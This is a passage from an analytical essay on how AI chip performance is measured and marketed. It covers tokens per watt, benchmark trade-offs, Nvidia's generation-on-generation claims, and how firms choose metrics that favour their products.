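Landauer's principle sets a lower limit of kT ln 2 on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The B300 uses about 7.9 × 10^−14 joules for one FP4 operation at its rated power, or 27 million times that limit. But one operation involves many bits, and a real transistor needs far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably and send signals along wires.

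In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI made a more practical estimate for today's type of transistor. They included the energy lost in switching, wiring and leakage, and put the limit at about 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with wide uncertainty. That is around 370 times the B300's efficiency. Chips would reach the limit in about 13 years if efficiency grew 55% a year, or about 22 years at 31%.

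### Tokens per second and the speed each user sees

Performance per watt becomes more complicated when people count tokens instead of operations, because the same machine can produce very different numbers of tokens depending on how many users it serves at once. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the GPUs load the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for one user. If they work on many users' answers together, they can load the weights once for everybody. This produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next one.

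A toy model shows the effect. Suppose each step takes a seconds to load the weights, plus b seconds for every user, and gives each user one token. With n users, each receives s = 1/(a + bn) tokens per second, and the system produces ns in total. Solving for n gives

total tokens per second = (1 − as) / b

The total falls in a straight line as the speed per user, s, rises, and reaches zero at s = 1/a. For example, an old system might have a = 5 milliseconds and b = 0.1 milliseconds. A new system that uses the same power loads weights four times as fast (a = 1.25) and handles each user twice as fast (b = 0.05).

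| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Old system, total | New system, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,000 | 19,500 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 15,500 | 15.5 |
| 190 | 500 | 15,250 | 30.5 |

Both systems stay the same from row to row. The ratio grows mainly because the old system is approaching its maximum speed. Above 200 tokens per second, the old system can't serve any users, so the ratio has no meaning. A vendor who advertises the new system as "up to" 30 times as efficient is telling the truth, but a customer who serves users at 20 tokens per second will get about twice the efficiency.

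Real systems also face this trade-off between speed per user and total output. In one set-up described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, estimate that a million output tokens from the model DeepSeek R1 cost about $0.56 on B200s at 50 tokens per second per user, and about $4 at 125. They compare this with Anthropic's "fast mode", which offered about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price.

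### Huang's claim of 35 to 50 times

InferenceX is an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on hundreds of chips. It measures the whole trade-off between total output and speed per user, and SemiAnalysis repeats the tests as software improves. Huang showed its results in his March 2026 keynote (transcript in NVIDIA, 2026). He compared Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, with Grace Blackwell, which links 72 GPUs in a rack. He said Moore's law would have given about one and a half times the performance. A year earlier, he had promised 35 times the performance per watt, and he said SemiAnalysis had since accused him of "sandbagging" because the true figure was 50.

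NVIDIA had used the two numbers slightly differently a month earlier. In a February blog post, it claimed up to a 50-fold gain in throughput per megawatt for the GB300 version of the rack, and up to a 35-fold reduction in cost per token.

Huang's figure for Moore's law is close to the gain in the chips' specifications. In FP16, the H100 reaches 1.4 teraFLOP/s per watt and the B300 reaches about 2.0, or 1.45 times as much. The ratio is the same in FP8. The other improvements come from several changes Nvidia made at once.

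The most obvious factor in these comparisons is the number format, since Blackwell supports FP4 and Hopper doesn't. Comparing the Hopper H100 in FP8 with the Blackwell B300 in FP4 raises the gain in rated efficiency from 1.45 to 4.5 times. The effect seems smaller in the benchmark. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 rack generated up to 100 times as many tokens per GPU as H100s when it used FP4, and up to 65 times as many when both used FP8. These figures don't measure performance per watt.

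The number of linked GPUs also matters, especially for a model like DeepSeek R1. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token uses only some of its parameters, 37 billion out of 671 billion. A layer has 256 "experts", and the model sends each token to eight of them. If 32 GPUs share one copy of the experts, they load each set of weights only once per step. Four separate servers with eight GPUs each would need four copies. Sharing requires a lot of communication between GPUs, which can send each other 900 gigabytes a second within the rack, compared with 50 to 100 over an ordinary network between servers.

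A comparison of two Blackwell systems shows roughly how much the rack contributes. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a 72-GPU rack generated just under three times as many tokens as a GPU in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the rack had almost no advantage, because the groups of users were small enough for one server to handle.

Software improved over the same period. Huang said in the keynote that Nvidia's updates had raised customers' average from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 on the same systems, a sevenfold gain. NVIDIA's February post reports gains of up to five times in four months for fast responses on the GB200. Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, cut the cost of a million tokens on a GB300 from $2.35 to $0.11 at 150 tokens per second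 per user. That is a larger gain than most new chips achieve, and it needed no new hardware. But in one of their tests, the H200's performance hadn't changed in four months because its software was already mature.

We can't simply multiply these factors to reach 50. FP4, for example, also reduces the data the GPUs have to load, which changes the benefit of sharing weights across a rack. The factors are also hard to separate because the gain depends so much on the speed per user. The table shows the main results for Blackwell racks compared with Hopper.

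| Workload | Measure | Speed per user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Tokens per dollar | 40 tokens per second | 9.7 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | Tokens per dollar | 116 tokens per second | 65 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | Tokens per GPU | 116 tokens per second | Up to 100 times |
| GB300 on agentic tasks, as NVIDIA reported in February | Tokens per megawatt | Not stated | Up to 50 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | Tokens per megawatt | Not stated | Up to 15 times |

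The first row is probably the most relevant for ordinary chatbots. Patel and colleagues found that companies selling access to DeepSeek R1 typically served it at about 35 tokens per second per user. Near that speed, a customer would have seen about a tenfold improvement, which is still very large for one generation. The higher figures matter for coding agents and other services whose users will pay for fast responses.

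In 2024 Huang promised up to 30 times the performance of the H100. SemiAnalysis objected that the comparison used the worst case for the older chip and a reasonable case for the new one. Patel and colleagues now say that Huang underpromised. Their measurements support a gain that large, but the earlier objection still applies to how people use the figure, because the largest ratios occur at speeds where Hopper produces few tokens.

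The choice of model can reverse a ranking. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack on part of the curve for two newer models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. For a third, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's eight-GPU servers beat its 72-GPU racks.

### The same problem with Rubin

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is a clearer example because SemiAnalysis compared one set of Rubin results with several baselines. The cloud company CoreWeave published figures showing that a Rubin rack generated ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, point out that the GB200 results came from 2025 and used year-old software. They also compared Rubin with current GB300 results.

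| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Gain over GB200 with 2025 software | Gain over GB300 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3 times | About 2 times |
| 150 | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach it | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach it | GB300 can't reach it |

The advertised factor of ten therefore comes from the most favourable speed and the older baseline. Ibarra and colleagues explain that the 5.4 is high because the GB300 is at the last point on its curve, as in the toy model. The old baseline is arguably fair, since Rubin's software is also at an early stage and will improve. But a company choosing between the two in July 2026 could buy a GB300 with current software, so the last column is more useful to it.

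SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's figures, which came from a pre-production rack. NVIDIA later reported up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results when NVIDIA published them. The coding sessions involve much longer inputs than CoreWeave's test, so the two figures needn't contradict each other.

The definition of tokens per megawatt varies. CoreWeave divided output tokens by the power of all the GPUs. InferenceX normally divides them by the power of only the GPUs that generate them, leaving out those that process the user's input. If half of the GPUs process input, InferenceX's method gives a result twice as high. Ibarra and colleagues converted their own data to CoreWeave's method before comparing the systems.

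### What MLPerf adds

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is an older and more formal benchmark that tests both training and running models. In its main "closed" category, all participants must use the same model and reach the same accuracy, which prevents a firm from gaining speed by making the answers worse. Participants publish their configurations and can challenge each other's results before release. They can also submit power readings taken with a meter during the test, which avoids the problems with TDP.

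To keep responses fast, MLPerf limits how long users wait. In the 2025 tests with Meta's Llama 2 70B model, the standard server limit was 200 milliseconds per token (5 tokens per second), and a stricter interactive version allowed 40 milliseconds (25 tokens per second). Fixed limits make it harder for a vendor to choose a flattering point on the curve, but results under these limits are a poor guide to services that run at 100 tokens per second or more.

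MLPerf's main weakness is that participation is voluntary. A firm can choose to enter only the chips and tests on which it expects to do well, and power readings are optional. Vendors' engineers also tune many of the entries, so the results show what a system can do when experts set it up, and an ordinary customer may get less. Part of any improvement between rounds comes from tuning, as it did in the A100 results that Dally reported.

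InferenceX avoids some of these problems by testing continuously and publishing the whole curve, but it also depends on Nvidia and AMD, which provided hardware and whose engineers helped to optimise the configurations. AMD hadn't submitted results for two of its older chips using the technique that processes input and generates output on separate GPUs, perhaps because of software problems. A gap between AMD and Nvidia on InferenceX can therefore reflect how much engineering each firm has put into a particular model.

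### Why power and tokens matter to buyers

The best argument for these metrics is that power limits how much computing a site can do. Huang pointed out in the keynote that a one-gigawatt data centre will never become a two-gigawatt one. If an operator can't get more power, doubling the tokens per watt doubles the tokens it can sell. Tokens are also closer than FLOP/s to what AI companies charge for, and token output depends on memory, networking and software as well as arithmetic.

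Electricity is only a small part of the cost of a token. That cost is

cost per million tokens = 10^6 × hourly cost / (3,600 × tokens per second)

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its operator $3.57 an hour, including its share of the data centre, and that a million output tokens cost $4.18 when each user receives 350 tokens per second. Each GPU must therefore generate about 237 tokens per second, which is less than one user receives. They also estimate output at 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, so each GPU accounts for about 3.4 kilowatts of the site's power. At $100 per megawatt-hour, that power costs $0.34 an hour, less than a tenth of the GPU's hourly cost.

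A chip can therefore improve by different amounts on performance per watt and cost per token. A Rubin GPU costs 51% more per hour than a GB300 and 94% more than a GB200. At speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin generates about twice as many tokens per megawatt as current Blackwell systems, but its cost per token is only about 1.5 times lower than the GB200's. Cost per token should matter more to an operator with spare power.

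Huang argued that a chip with the wrong architecture is too expensive even if it's free, because a gigawatt site costs about $40 billion before anyone installs a computer. Spread over 15 years, the site costs $2.7 billion a year, and electricity adds about $0.9 billion. A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs at $3.57 an hour each would cost roughly $9.3 billion a year in total. On these figures, a free chip would match Rubin's cost per token if it generated about 38% as many tokens per watt. Huang's claim is right for chips that generate fewer tokens per watt than that, and for chips that generate somewhat more if power is scarce and every extra token earns a profit.

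### Revenue per gigawatt

Huang also estimated how much revenue a gigawatt of power could generate. He divided the power equally among four kinds of service, from a free one to an expensive one with fast responses, and multiplied the number of tokens from each service by its price per token. By this estimate, Blackwell would generate five times as much revenue as Hopper, and Rubin five times as much as Blackwell.

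The result depends heavily on the prices. Suppose an old system can generate 100 million cheap tokens or 2 million fast ones in an hour, and a new system can generate 200 million or 20 million. Both spend half their time on each kind. If cheap tokens sell for $3 per million and fast ones for $45, revenue rises from $195 to $750 an hour, or 3.8 times. But customers might not buy ten times as many fast tokens at the old price. If the price of fast tokens falls to $10 per million, the new system earns $400 an hour, only about twice the old system's $195.

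In *GTC 2026 recap*, Glenn Lockwood (2026), who writes about supercomputing, criticises this use of revenue per gigawatt, first because it ignores the cost of building the data centre. He scales up the cost of a Microsoft site to estimate that a gigawatt data centre would cost about $10 billion, a third of the yearly revenue that Huang's chart gave for Blackwell. The true cost is probably higher. Patel and colleagues put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.3 million, so if each rack accounts for 200 kilowatts, the 5,000 racks in a gigawatt data centre would cost $16.5 billion without the building.

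Lockwood also suspected that Nvidia would raise its prices to capture much of the gain, and that Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell. The estimates from Ibarra and colleagues don't support this, since Rubin's hourly cost per GPU is less than twice the GB200's. Buyers seem to get most of the benefit at high speeds, at least before any further price rises.

Lockwood's point about depreciation is harder to settle. He cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70–80% in two years, so first-year revenue won't last. A new system may also take a year to start earning much. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released its first model trained on such systems more than a year later. Huang, however, said that cloud prices for the six-year-old A100 generation were rising. Both can be true while chips are scarce,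 but an investor who assumes that the shortage will last is forecasting the market.

Lockwood's last objection is that Huang assumes in his calculation that every GPU runs at full capacity all year. If the GPUs are busy only half the time, revenue halves but most costs stay the same, so the cost per token almost doubles. Lockwood still thinks buyers can get better value from Rubin than from Blackwell, and that Nvidia is right to focus on power, tokens per second and the trade-off with response speed.

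## Do firms promote the metrics that favour their products?

Nvidia advertises its systems mainly by performance per watt and cost per token, and they do very well on both. Its customers may care most about those metrics, or Nvidia may have chosen them because they make its products look good. Almost any metric a firm mentions will make something it sells look good, so the second explanation is easier to test in a stricter form. The stricter form predicts that a firm will stress the metric on which its products compare best, and that it will change metrics when its products or customers change.

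The hypothesis would be hard to defend if firms kept using metrics on which they had fallen behind, or voluntarily published figures that made their products look bad. It would also be weaker if competitors with different strengths all promoted the same metric, because that would suggest that customers were asking for it. The evidence consists of individual cases, and it is easy to pick the ones that fit the hypothesis.

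### Six firms and their metrics

ASML and TSMC advertise metrics close to what they sell. In January 2024 ASML said its newest lithography machines could print features 1.7 times smaller than the previous type, for 2.9 times the transistor density (1.7² ≈ 2.9). TSMC's marketing chief, Godfrey Cheng, argued on the company's blog in 2019 that Moore's law was about density and was not dead. When TSMC announced its A14 process in April 2025, it gave the gains in speed, power and density over its 2 nm process. Neither firm included price in these headline figures, but AMD, which competes with a more expensive rival, claimed in June 2025 up to 40% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200.

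When Google announced its Ironwood TPU in April 2025, it gave the speed of a "pod" of 9,216 linked chips, 42.5 exaFLOP/s, and called this more than 24 times the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan. But it was comparing its own FP8 speed with El Capitan's FP64 speed, the same kind of mismatch as in Huang's "exaflop" rack. The pod's speed works out to 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, about the same as the FP8 speed of Nvidia's B200, so Google's advantage was in how many chips it could link.

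| Firm | Main products | Metric promoted | What the firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI accelerators and racks | Tokens per watt, up 35 to 50 times (March 2026) | Credit for networking and software as well as chips |
| Intel | Processors, and manufacturing for other firms | Transistors per package, 1 trillion by 2030 (August 2022) | A reason to invest in its factories and packaging |
| TSMC | Processed wafers | Speed, power and density of each process (April 2025) | Attention to technical gains instead of wafer prices |
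| AMD | Processors and AI accelerators | Tokens per dollar, up to 40% more than the B200 (June 2025) | A comparison that rewards lower prices |
| ASML | Lithography machines | Transistor density, 2.9 times higher (January 2024) | A reason to buy its most expensive machines |
| Google | Cloud computing on its own TPUs | Speed of a whole pod (April 2025) | Credit for linking thousands of chips |

All six firms fit the first prediction, but this is weak evidence because customers have good reasons to ask for most of these metrics. The second prediction is a better test, and Nvidia and Intel have both changed which metrics they promote.

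### Nvidia's uses for a dead law

The graphics cards that Huang launched in September 2022 were much more expensive than the previous generation. Nvidia priced the RTX 4080 at $1,199, compared with $699 for the RTX 3080 at its launch in 2020. Sims describes Huang's remark that Moore's law was dead as a response to criticism of such price increases. Huang blamed manufacturing. In the answer HotHardware recorded, he said a chip now took about four months to make and denied that TSMC was trying to capture more profit.

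Manufacturing costs had probably risen, but they don't fully explain the prices. Nvidia also announced a cheaper version of the RTX 4080 at $899, then withdrew it after complaints that the name was misleading. In January 2023 it launched a card with the same specifications under the name RTX 4070 Ti, for $799. The cost of making the card is unlikely to have fallen by $100 in under four months.

In the same answer, Huang offered a measure of progress that didn't depend on transistors. The new cards came with DLSS 3, AI software that fills in pixels and creates whole frames that the GPU hasn't calculated in the usual way. If the software fills in three-quarters of one frame and creates all of the next, the GPU calculates only one in eight of the pixels on the screen. Huang counted this as an eightfold increase in throughput, which he said "more than overcame the weakness of Moore's Law". Nvidia's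 older cards couldn't create whole frames, so the new cards improved far more in frames displayed than in frames calculated. Some players objected that generated frames weren't equivalent to calculated ones, and whether they are depends on how good the generated ones look.

Prices can't be Huang's only motive, because he has been declaring Moore's law dead since 2017, according to Sims. A broader commercial motive fits the whole period. Nvidia sells accelerators as an alternative to ordinary processors, and they are easier to sell if ordinary processors have stopped improving quickly. In a March 2026 keynote, Huang said that Moore's law "has run out of steam" and presented accelerated computing as the new approach, according to Nvidia's transcript.

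A weak Moore's law also makes Nvidia's gains look larger. Early in that keynote, Huang described the law as performance doubling every couple of years at about the same price. Hopper dates from 2022 and Blackwell from 2024, so by his definition the law would have doubled performance between them. But when he presented Blackwell's 50-fold gain, he said Moore's law would have given about 1.5 times, a figure that fits the chips' rated efficiency but not his earlier definition. The lower baseline makes Blackwell's gain 33 times what Moore's law would have given, rather than 25 times.

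### From chips to racks to data centres

Nvidia has also changed the unit it measures. Huang joked in the 2026 keynote that he used to hold up a chip when he said "Hopper", but "Vera Rubin" now means an entire system. In the 2025 keynote, he compared the combined speed of all the GPUs in one tightly linked group. Rev's transcript of that speech, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, gives the figures as 1 for Hopper, 68 for Blackwell and 900 for Rubin.

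Most of the growth came from adding GPU dies. A Hopper group had 8 dies, a Blackwell rack has 144, and the largest Rubin system then planned had 576. Per die, Blackwell was 3.8 times as fast as Hopper, and Rubin was 12.5 times as fast. Part of those gains probably came from moving from FP8 to FP4.

In a video in its 2026 keynote, Nvidia went further and claimed 40 million times more compute in ten years. The baseline was a 2016 computer with eight GPUs and a speed of 170 teraFLOP/s. A Rubin rack, at 3.6 exaFLOP/s, is about 21,000 times as fast. If the 40 million refers to speed, Nvidia was comparing one computer with about 1,900 racks, and 16-bit operations with 4-bit ones.

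These changes match the second prediction, since Nvidia now sells racks and helps to plan whole data centres. However, customers' needs changed too. A company that serves a huge model on 72 linked GPUs needs to know how fast the rack is, which it can't work out from the speed of a single chip.

### How many GPUs are in a rack?

In March 2025 Nvidia changed what it counts as a GPU. It had counted a Blackwell package, which has two dies, as one GPU. Huang said that this "was wrong" because it made the names of the linked systems confusing, and that each die would count as a GPU from then on. Nvidia therefore named its coming Rubin rack the NVL144, although it would hold 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell NVL72.

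The new definition also changed the sales figures. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that the four largest cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages in 2025. That is a rise of 38% if we count packages, which is closer to the growth in the number of units that customers install. But the Blackwell packages contained 3.6 million dies, and a Hopper GPU has one, so the rise is 177% if we count dies, which is closer to the growth in silicon.

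Some reporters explained the change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) said that each Blackwell GPU had two dies and that Huang thought Nvidia had misnamed the rack. SiliconANGLE (2025), however, described a move from 72 GPUs to 144 as part of Nvidia's strategy of building larger systems, so its readers would reasonably have expected Rubin racks to hold twice as many GPUs.

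Nvidia then changed its mind and launched the rack in January 2026 as the Vera Rubin NVL72. *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (CRN Asia, 2026) quotes a senior director, Dion Harris, who said Nvidia was "just being consistent" with how it had talked about Blackwell. Lockwood noticed that Huang used the old name in his March keynote without comment.

It is now hard to tell whether the next rack, Rubin Ultra, has changed. In 2025 Nvidia called it the NVL576, for 144 packages with four dies each. In 2026 Huang said it would connect 144 GPUs. If a GPU is again a package and each package still has four dies, the rack still has 576 dies. Lockwood thought the rack on display looked half as dense as the one Nvidia had announced, but because the names had changed, Lockwood could not easily tell how much Nvidia had scaled it down.

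The renaming is mixed evidence that firms promote the metrics that favour their products. Counting dies doubled the advertised number of GPUs without changing the hardware, which is what a self-interested firm might do. But Nvidia later dropped that definition, and a firm that only wanted larger numbers would have kept it. Huang's explanation also made some technical sense, since the number of dies in a package can vary. Nvidia may have found that two definitions confused its customers.

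Recent chips are documented in less detail, which is another possible sign of selective emphasis. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's published information on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra tends to concentrate on AI performance. That suits Nvidia, since its newest chips have become worse at FP64. But Nvidia hasn't hidden the decline, since it lists Rubin's FP64 speed in its specifications. It may also be publishing less to keep its designs from competitors.

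### Intel before and after Gelsinger

In 2022 Gelsinger wanted Intel to become a major foundry, a firm that makes chips for others, and foundry customers have to commit to a process years before it is ready. Intel was also seeking public money for its factories. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, about two weeks before Gelsinger told Hot Chips that Moore's law was "alive and well". Gelsinger had to persuade investors, customers and officials, who would all have less reason to pay for advanced factories if transistors had stopped improving.

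In a company description from July 2024, Intel promotes its manufacturing and packaging services, then promises, "Our pursuit of Moore's Law will not rest" (Intel, 2024). Intel may also have a less commercial reason for this promise, since Moore co-founded the company and the law is part of its identity.

Lip-Bu Tan, who took over in March 2025, soon sounded very different. Oreskovic (2025), in *Did Intel's CEO just signal that the chipmaker could abandon Moore's Law?*, reports that Tan told investors that July he did not believe that "if you build it, they will come". He said he would invest in 14A, the planned successor to Intel's current 18A process, only if he was confident of an acceptable return, which would require a significant outside customer as well as Intel's own products.

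Some observers thought Tan was indirectly threatening the US government, which would otherwise have to rely on TSMC for the most advanced chips. The following month, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. The timing doesn't prove the observers right, but if they were, Intel used doubts about its future processes for much the same purpose as it had used confidence in Moore's law, so we can't judge which statement to believe from its motive alone.

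*Intel exudes optimism about 14A node* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Tan was saying Intel was "going big time into 14A". TechSpot (2026) reports that he later said several potential customers were interested. It also reports that Elon Musk plans to use 18A and 14A in Terafab, a factory venture involving Intel and three of Musk's companies.

Intel's metrics have changed as well. Intel (2026) announced in June that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, offers 9% more performance at the same power, or 18% less power at the same performance. The announcement doesn't mention Moore's law. Density would have been a poor selling point, because the standard cells in 18A-P come in the same two heights as those in 18A, and the spacing between gates seems to be the same too.

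Even the gain in performance per watt depends on which of Intel's two figures one uses. It is 9% if one uses the figure of 9% more performance at the same power, but 22% (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22) if one uses the figure of 18% less power at the same performance. Both can be true because a chip uses disproportionately more power as it runs faster. TSMC gives the same two kinds of figure for its own processes, so this is an industry convention rather than a trick of Intel's.

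At the Computex trade fair that month, Intel promoted yet another metric. CEOInterviews.AI's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Delivers Major COMPUTEX 2026 Keynote in Taiwan* (2026) records an Intel executive saying that a rack of the company's new Xeon 6+ processors could run up to 150,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with a language model. He called agents per rack one of "the new metrics that are emerging". The rack has over 36,000 processor cores, so the claim amounts to about four agents per core. Intel didn't say how much work each agent does, and an agent that compiles large programs needs far more computing than one that fetches web pages.

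The metric suits Intel. It sells few AI accelerators but many ordinary processors, and this processor has 288 small cores. Intel also has a reasonable technical argument. Agents run tools, read files and test code. Ordinary processors do this work, and Intel's demonstration used those processors more heavily than GPUs.

Intel still uses some of its old language. It mentioned Moore's law in a May 2025 article about cooling chips. An undated conference abstract from SEMI, an industry association, describes Naga Chandrasekaran, the head of Intel's foundry business, as looking forward to a "trillion-transistor" future. Overall, Intel's emphasis seems to have shifted from transistors to power and racks, as the hypothesis predicts, though a new chief executive with a different style may explain some of the change.

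### The clock speed contest

Around 2000, processor firms made a more complete switch from one metric to another. Buyers of personal computers often compared processors by clock speed alone. But a processor's speed on a given program is

instructions per second = instructions per cycle × cycles per second

Suppose one processor completes 0.8 instructions per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles a second, and another completes 1.1 at 1.2 GHz. The first does 1.20 billion instructions a second and the second 1.32 billion. The second is 10% faster, although the first has a 25% higher clock speed.

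AMD and Intel at first competed on clock speed. AMD announced a 1 GHz processor on 6 March 2000, two days before Intel. That November, Intel launched the Pentium 4 at up to 1.5 GHz. The chip split each instruction into more, shorter steps, which allowed a faster clock but often meant less work per cycle.

Competitors that couldn't match those clock speeds began to attack the metric. In July 2001 Apple gave a presentation on "the megahertz myth" and showed an 867 MHz PowerPC chip beating a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 at selected tasks in the image editor Photoshop. In October AMD, which had been proud of reaching 1 GHz first, started naming its processors by performance rating. The Athlon XP 1800+ ran at 1.53 GHz. AMD officially based the rating on its own older chips, but many buyers took it as a comparison with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4.

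Intel stopped using clock speed as its main selling point once its own products no longer benefited from it. Its Pentium M laptop chip of 2003 did more work per cycle and could compete with Pentium 4s that had much higher clock speeds. In 2004 Intel introduced model numbers that didn't state the clock speed, and cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 because faster clocks produced too much heat. When Steve Jobs announced in 2005 that Apple would switch to Intel's chips, he justified the decision by citing performance per watt.

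This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because all three firms changed their message when their products changed. But a self-interested argument can still be right. Apple chose tasks that suited its chip, but Apple was right that clock speed was a poor way to compare processors of different designs.

### Who believes the claims?

Nvidia's largest customers can check its figures. Huang said in March 2026 that the five biggest cloud companies made up 60% of Nvidia's business. Such companies can test a system on their own software before ordering thousands more, and some design competing chips. Lockwood points out that none of the three leading AI models at the time depended exclusively on Nvidia's technology, so the best AI developers had alternatives.

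Specialists have learned to correct for the way Nvidia reports performance by halving its figures. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) list three rules of what they call "Jensen math". Nvidia quotes sparse speeds, which they say nobody uses, and it had begun to count dies as GPUs. It also adds together the data a GPU can send and receive, although networking firms normally quote one direction. The 1.8 terabytes per second that Nvidia advertises for Blackwell's links is 0.9 each way.

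Lockwood argues that AI firms make claims their main customers will discount because they have to appeal to investors as well as engineers. He counted how often Huang said "tokens" in the 2026 keynote, and found that Huang used the word when talking about money and hardly ever when describing what AI could do. Lockwood thinks the complicated charts are meant for investors, although they look as if they are for engineers. A year earlier, in *GTC 2025 recap*, Lockwood (2025) had complained that such charts leave out the price of the equipment.

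Investors don't automatically believe firms' claims either. Dyos (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% during the 2025 keynote, in which Huang claimed that Blackwell had 40 times Hopper's performance on one kind of model. But most investors can't run a benchmark. Officials who award subsidies or write rules may also have to rely on published specifications, which are often explained to them by firms that want something from them.

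A firm may also exaggerate because its competitors do. Suppose every vendor quotes sparse speeds, and experts halve them. A vendor whose chip has a dense speed of 1,000 teraFLOP/s can advertise 2,000, which experts will read correctly. If it advertises 1,000, less informed readers will think the chip is half as fast as a competitor's with the same dense speed, and a careless expert may halve the figure. Patel and colleagues joked that AMD was missing an opportunity to count each of the eight small dies in an MI300X accelerator as a GPU, and so advertise an eight-GPU server as having 64.

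Firms are usually more careful where a misleading statement could get them sued. Intel's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2025, lists a possible "pause or discontinuation" of 14A among the risks to its business. Tan's video about going "big time" into 14A came out in the month the report's cover gives for its share count. Both statements could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the video would have missed an important condition.

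### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Optimistic forecasts can become more accurate because people believe them. A new chip process needs lithography machines, chemicals, measuring equipment and design software at about the same time, and a firm that develops any one of these too early earns little from it. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry therefore published a shared roadmap, which later became international. It set out the dimensions chips should reach each year and marked the targets nobody yet knew how to meet, so that suppliers and researchers knew what to work on.

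A shared date makes it more likely that all the suppliers for a new process will be ready together. Suppose a process needs four suppliers, and each has a 70% chance of being ready in a given year if they plan separately. The chance that all four are ready is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If a roadmap raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the chance for all four rises to 81%.

The roadmap also makes each supplier more willing to invest. Suppose one of them must spend $100 million to be ready and will earn $300 million if the other three are ready too. Without the roadmap, its expected earnings are 0.7³ × $300 million, or $103 million, which barely covers the cost. With the roadmap, they are $257 million. Suppliers that expect Moore's law to continue will invest more, which makes it more likely to continue.

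Nvidia now publishes its own roadmap. Huang said in 2025 that he shows customers future products two or three years ahead because they need that long to arrange land, power and money for a data centre. Patel and colleagues add that Nvidia announced the Rubin Ultra rack early partly to give suppliers time to prepare. These announcements also encourage customers to wait for Nvidia's next product instead of buying a competitor's, so coordination and self-interest are hard to separate.

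Belief can't overcome physical limits or a lack of demand. HotHardware notes that the 2015 edition of the international roadmap expected transistors to stop shrinking in 2021, but manufacturers kept making them smaller. Nvidia announced a chip called Rubin CPX in September 2025 with three launch partners, but it was missing from Huang's keynote in March 2026. Tan's condition for 14A could itself weaken demand, because customers may hesitate to choose a process that Intel might cancel, and Intel didn't want to pay for it without customers.

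### What incentives explain

Several statements don't fit the hypothesis well. The clearest example is Gelsinger's admission that doubling had slowed to nearly three years, which didn't help him find the foundry customers he was still looking for. But he made it in a talk at a university, and he still maintained that Moore's law was alive.

Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain seems to be only partly a counterexample. He openly credited much of the gain to shorter number formats, a real concession because it told readers how much of the gain came from reducing precision. But he credited very little to manufacturing, which was convenient for Nvidia because TSMC does the manufacturing, and a small contribution from TSMC leaves more of the credit for Nvidia.

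Performance per watt is a stronger counterexample, because operators who are short of power would want this metric no matter who sold them chips. Nvidia's competitors promote it too. In 2025, AMD set a target of making its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient by 2030, and Google said Ironwood delivered twice the performance per watt of its previous TPU. Nvidia's interest is easier to see in the details of its comparisons, such as the response speed it chooses.

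A firm's incentives seem to explain fairly well which metric it puts first, how it defines the unit and which baseline it uses, but they are much worse at predicting whether the figure is correct. Huang had an obvious interest in claiming a huge gain in performance per watt, yet SemiAnalysis's tests supported his claim. Gelsinger also had an interest in a rising number of transistors per package, and Rubin's transistor count is in line with his schedule.

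A firm's motive for making a claim mainly makes the claim weaker evidence. Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a firm with a strong motive would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim should then raise our confidence only from 50% to 60%, because the firm would probably have made it even if it were false. The motive is a good reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true than it was before the firm made it. Suppose such a test would confirm the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If the test does confirm it, our confidence should rise from 60% to 93%.

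## How does the choice of metric change an AI forecast based on computing power?

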